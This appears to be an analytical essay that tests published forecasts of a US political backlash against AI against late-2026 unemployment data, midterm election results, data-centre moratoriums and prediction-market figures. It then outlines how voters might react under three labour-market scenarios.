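Trade policy also differed from a thermostat in its timing. Tariffs came years after the worst of the China shock and stayed after it was over. If AI policy follows that pattern, the industry could progress rapidly for several years with little national restraint, then face limits that last long after the job losses that prompted them have slowed.

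## Published forecasts and what the evidence says about them

Several writers have forecast a political backlash against AI, but few give a date or a probability, and they disagree about what would trigger it. The November votes and the latest employment figures provide an early test of most of these forecasts.

### Two points of unemployment

Hall made the most precise of these forecasts in May 2026. In his Free Systems essay, he predicted that a real backlash will start if unemployment rises by at least 2 percentage points and the public has a clear story that AI is to blame. He calls the number "obviously arbitrary" and sets no deadline. He expects voters to then demand bans on AI in particular sectors, much heavier taxes, and a rule requiring employers to get their workers' consent before automating.

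Hall chose a two-point threshold because of the rule of thumb that the governing party loses a point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment. He notes that losing 2 points would have turned Trump's 2024 win into a defeat. Losing 1 point would also have been enough, because Trump won the popular vote by about 1.5 points and Pennsylvania, the decisive state, by 1.7, and each point lost to the opponent narrows the gap by two. By Hall's reasoning, the threshold could therefore be half as high.

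Hall uses "backlash" to mean voters demanding punitive policies on AI. A rule that links unemployment to votes can help predict when a party will lose the presidency, but not when voters will make such demands.

Some demands that fit Hall's definition were made without any rise in unemployment. Ohio towns banned large data centres, and Sanders introduced his moratorium bill two months before Hall's essay appeared. Hall could attribute the town votes to the usual resistance to big buildings, but not the Sanders bill, which demands laws against job losses. Some politicians evidently make such demands without a two-point rise in unemployment, though it may still take one for most voters to care about them.

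### The labour market in late 2026

Unemployment is far from Hall's threshold. It fell from 4.1% to 4.0% in November, the lowest rate since January 2025, according to Inquisitr's *U.S. employers shed 6,000 jobs even as unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026). Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) puts the number of unemployed people at 6.9 million. A two-point rise would add about 3.5 million people.

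The unemployment rate fell to 4% in November because people stopped looking for work. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The labour force shrank by about 178,000 that month and by 1 million over the year. If all of that million were still looking for work, the rate would be about 4.6%. Many of them have probably retired or left the country, so hidden unemployment is smaller than this figure implies. Wages rose by 3% over the year and prices by 3.7%, so even workers who kept their jobs became poorer on average.

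Economists disagree about what this means. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics told clients that the economy cannot add many jobs because most people who want one already have one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union sees a "low hire, low fire" economy with few openings. Andrew Husby of BNP Paribas expects job growth to stay slow while productivity accounts for more of economic growth. That would be a mild version of the boom without jobs that Hall worries about. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* linked the weak hiring to interest rates and inflation.

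White-collar employment looks worse than total employment. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

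The researchers found that employers had never hired the missing workers, rather than laying them off. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed in the wider economy. That pattern suggests AI played a part, though the researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. The decline began only five months after ChatGPT appeared, when few firms could have used it to replace anyone, so AI is unlikely to explain its start.

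If each of the 1.5 million missing jobs had left one more person unemployed, the unemployment rate would be about 0.9 points higher, less than half of Hall's threshold. The actual effect is smaller because many of the people who would have held those jobs are doing other work. A slump in office hiring could therefore last for years without raising unemployment enough to meet Hall's threshold for a backlash.

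### Which party takes up the issue

Leicht told ChinaTalk, about three months before the midterms, that much smaller losses could be enough if they came suddenly in one industry or place, because so many politicians would gain from publicising them. He imagines some companies failing and blaming AI, 20,000 people losing their jobs, and the press reporting that AI was responsible. He thinks losses among junior office workers would matter most, because few Americans identify with a laid-off 60-year-old steelworker, but many have a child studying for a professional career.

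He also expected fairly quiet midterms. Both parties would then study the results and conclude that they had to act before the next election, so serious policy would begin in 2027.

Leicht's earlier *AI & Jobs*, written soon after the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, forecast that Democrats would campaign on jobs and against technology companies, while Republicans would defend growth and new blue-collar work. Democrats who already attack big corporations could easily add AI companies to the list. Republicans are in power as AI spreads and have befriended its executives, so voters would not believe them if they turned against it. AI also mainly threatens young office workers in cities, who tend to vote Democratic, and Republicans could treat those workers' losses as somebody else's problem. Leicht therefore warned against counting on job losses to produce strong regulation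 of AI.

The 2026 campaign partly bore him out. Democrats did run against technology companies, though more over electricity bills than over jobs. Trump said that as a mayor or governor he would want a data centre because "the jobs are enormous" (PBS, *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*). Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor of Florida, rejected a year-long moratorium. The labour market also supports a Republican message about blue-collar work. *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?* (Guastella, 2026) cites a Burning Glass analysis that found the unemployment gap between workers with and without degrees had shrunk.

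But Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reported in August that candidates of both parties were distancing themselves from data centres, and the Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania promised a moratorium. Leicht seems to have been right about the president and his close allies but wrong about many Republicans running for state office. His argument about incumbents could also come to apply to Democrats. If a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, Democrats will be governing while AI spreads, and Republicans will be free to attack it.

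Battiston and colleagues predicted in 2024 that parties would leave AI alone because it does not sharply divide the public. The prediction failed when Democrats campaigned heavily against data centres. The lack of division still helps explain why the campaign seems to have won them few votes, since Republican candidates could take the same position. But a party takes a risk if it ignores an issue on which voters mostly agree, so both parties could pass restrictions that had not won either of them an election.

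### An election about AI, or a movement to ban it

In *The Coming AI Backlash*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire goes further than Hall or Leicht and forecasts that AI policy will be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election. He cites two studies that found the capabilities of leading models doubling about every four months since 2024. He calculates that at that rate, models will be 250 times more capable by the election. He expects job losses, hacking, government surveillance and AI's use in war to make the technology personal for voters. He considers both today's near-absence of federal regulation and a "draconian pause" politically unsustainable.

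McGuire's forecast is weakest where it infers public concern from AI capability. A doubling every four months means six doublings in two years, or a 64-fold increase. Yet after roughly two years of such growth, hardly any Americans named AI as their most important issue this spring. McGuire could plausibly reply that people notice a technology only once it affects their work, but then his forecast would depend on how fast employers replace people, which the models' doubling time does not show. His list of dangers makes the forecast less dependent on the economy than Hall's. A serious cyberattack, for example, could make AI the main issue of 2028 with unemployment still at 4%.

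*Artificial Debates*, a post on a blog that applies social science to AI, forecasts something more radical. It argues that public anger will not organise itself. An opportunistic political force will notice the anger and build a professional movement around it, with the demand "ban it" in place of careful regulation. It gives three reasons:

- A simple radical slogan spreads better than a complicated moderate one.
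- Many voters already agree. In a British survey, the two most hostile groups made up 45% of the population, and over 80% of each was concerned about AI.
- Nobody has told the public why AI is worth building, so a politician who asks that question will get no convincing answer.

The post also points out that the United States once banned alcohol, which many people liked, for thirteen years.

The post's argument about political entrepreneurs looks sound. Sanders, Hawley and several Democratic candidates all found an audience in 2026 that other politicians had neglected. The forecast of a ban on AI itself has less support. Every ban that voters passed in November was on buildings, and a person can vote for one and still use chatbots. The post also treats concern as readiness to act, although the petitions that Battiston and colleagues wrote showed how much the two can differ. By comparison,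 supporters of Prohibition had campaigned for decades, and many of them voted on that issue alone. Opponents of AI have not yet shown that they have many such voters.

### What forecasters and traders expect

Some of these claims have numerical forecasts. Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* collects estimates of the percentage who will name AI or technology as the country's most important problem in January 2028. On Manifold, people bet play money on similar questions. *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027* is a prediction market, where the price of a bet implies a probability. Hall also cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey of economists about unemployment.

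| Event | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share naming AI or technology the most important problem, January 2028 (Metaculus) | 19.3% (August 2025) | 11.7% (July 2026) |
| AI among voters' five most important issues before the 2028 election (Manifold) | 66% likely (February 2026) | |
| AI ranks at least as high as abortion in Gallup's 2028 polling on the most important problem (Manifold) | 67% likely (February 2026) | 60% likely (May 2026) |
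| A data centre moratorium before 2027 (prediction market) | 92.5% likely (May 2026) | |
| Unemployment in 2030 if AI progresses rapidly (economists) | 6% | |

The Metaculus estimate fell by about 40% during a year in which models improved quickly and disputes over data centres spread. Forecasters seem to have learned that an issue can fill the news and still rank low with voters. Even 11.7% would be a large change, since only 3% named AI in October's NBC News poll and that share would have to roughly quadruple in fifteen months. One listed reason for a lower figure is that all technology issues together had been scoring under 0.5%, while immigration scored 14% and inflation 9%. The Manifold prices have also slipped, but they are weak evidence because they come from a few traders using play money.

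The market behind the 92.5% counted local pauses, so the figure is not a forecast of a national halt. An 18-month pause in Manitowoc County and a 60-day pause in Durham were enough to qualify, and the commentary accompanying the market described steep obstacles to the Sanders bill. Some reactions to the midterms also generalized from the local to the national. *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* (Curi, 2026) described a warning shot to Silicon Valley, and *What the midterm results actually mean for the future of AI* (Minevich, 2026) told readers to prepare for a slowdown. The analysts cited in *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* (Kanchwala) were more careful. They said that tighter rules might delay projects or move them elsewhere, where they would still train models.

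If AI progresses rapidly, the economists expect unemployment to reach 6% by 2030, up from 4.0% today. That two-point rise would match Hall's threshold, but 2030 is after the next presidential election. Their general forecast is about 5%, a rise of one point. They agree more about the technology than about its effects. Under rapid progress, their forecasts of the share of adults in the labour force in 2050 range from about 45% to 65%, compared with 61.8% now.

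### Three possible courses

Nobody has observed how voters react to a boom that destroys jobs, so any prediction is a judgement based on their reactions to recessions, imports and robots. The table shows who would probably want limits on AI in three situations, depending on whether people judge by their own finances, by how people around them are doing or by how the whole country is doing.

| Situation | Own finances | Neighbours and people like oneself | Whole country |
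|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment stays near 4% | People whose electricity bills rise, and few others | People near building sites, or with friends who have lost work | People everywhere, while they still expect job losses |
| Unemployment rises by 2 points and output grows fast | The newly jobless and those who fear they are next | People in cities with many office workers, whatever their own job | People everywhere who care more about jobs than about growth |
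| Graduates cannot find first jobs and the overall rate hardly moves | Graduates and the parents who support them | Their friends, classmates and neighbours | Many older and rural voters, if they see it as a national failure |

### If employment stays steady

The polls and the local votes suggest that most of the early steps from economic fear to political backlash occur while employment is steady. Salience is the weakest step, because most voters still choose candidates based on other issues.

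Opponents don't need a national campaign where officials decide on single projects. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) found that by July local opposition had blocked or delayed dozens of projects worth billions of dollars, and interpreted these fights as a proxy for wider anxiety about AI, including its effect on jobs. The most likely result is slower and more expensive construction in some states, with little effect on the models that leading companies can train in the next few years. This judgement assumes that enough other states stay open to construction.

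Electricity bills and job fears may change at different times, and the effect on opposition would show which of them matters. If developers start paying all their own electricity costs and opposition collapses while people still expect job losses, voters were mainly protecting their own finances. If opposition survives the lower bills but fades after several years in which the predicted job losses do not come, voters were probably making a sociotropic judgement, based on the national economy. If they were judging by local experience, people who know somebody replaced by AI would stay opposed after others in the same state had lost interest.

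### If unemployment rises by two points during a boom

About 3.5 million more people would be out of work, and the economy would be among voters' top concerns. Belief and salience would both be strong. Blame would be the weakest condition, and Hall was right to make it a separate one.

Voters could blame the president or the Federal Reserve instead of AI. They usually blame the president, and the opposition party would have good reason to encourage that. Inquisitr reports that the Federal Reserve was widely expected to raise interest rates in December for the second time since September. AI would be easier to blame during strong growth than in a recession, because firms would be announcing record profits and job cuts at the same time, but the president would still be the easiest person to punish.

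These events seem more likely to change the government than to stop the training of new models. Growth would bring in tax revenue, which a new government could spend on benefits and public jobs. They would threaten frontier AI mainly if the winning candidate had promised limits during the campaign, because voters' anger would then be tied to a specific policy. Before 2029, Trump could veto any law imposing such limits.

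Nurses would be a good group for testing whether people's views on AI depend on their own finances, their local economy or the national economy. Their jobs would be fairly safe, and their pay would change little at first. Researchers could interview the same nurses before and after unemployment rose, some in cities with heavy office layoffs and some in towns with hardly any. If neither group came to want more limits on AI, personal finances would be the better explanation. If only the nurses in the hard-hit cities did, they would be responding to the local economy. If support for limits rose about equally in both groups, they would be responding to the national economy. Layoffs would probably be uneven enough for this comparison, since Hall notes that five states with 38% of the country's working-age population account for about half of its use of Anthropic's model Claude.

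### If graduates cannot find first jobs

The economy in late 2026 is already somewhere between steady employment and this course. Unemployment is low, but office employment is falling, and employers in industries that use AI are advertising fewer junior jobs. Hall notes that recent graduates, who used to have lower unemployment than workers in general, now have slightly higher unemployment. But that reversal came in late 2018, four years before ChatGPT, so graduates' troubles have causes other than AI. Voters may blame AI anyway. For example, a parent whose daughter has sent out two hundred applications will probably believe reports that AI does the work of junior staff.

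Partisanship is the weakest part of the forecast. Most of the people directly affected would be young, urban and Democratic, while workers without degrees may be doing well for a few years. Republicans could therefore defend the current economy, much as Leicht predicted, and block national laws. Leicht's point about parents is the best reason to doubt this, because Republicans have children at university too.

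The proposed policies would also do little to restrict frontier AI. Leicht tentatively favours a subsidy for hiring junior workers. Gene Sperling, an adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services, according to Irwin and Brown. Both policies would help graduates without restricting AI models. States governed by Democrats could go further and limit automation of junior work. California's choices would matter most, because most of the leading American developers have their headquarters there, but even a strict rule on hiring would not restrict the training of models. This course would probably produce several modest laws and few obstacles to new models, unless the slump spread to experienced workers.

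Parents' views could show how far the concern had spread, as they did in the Swedish study of family benefits. Researchers could compare parents whose children were just leaving university with parents of the same age and education whose children had already settled into jobs. If only the first group turned against AI, household self-interest would explain it. If the second group turned against it mainly where they knew families with unemployed graduates, that would suggest local judgement. A similar shift among childless pensioners in rural counties would be the clearest sign of sociotropic judgement, because few of them would have a graduate in the family or among their neighbours.
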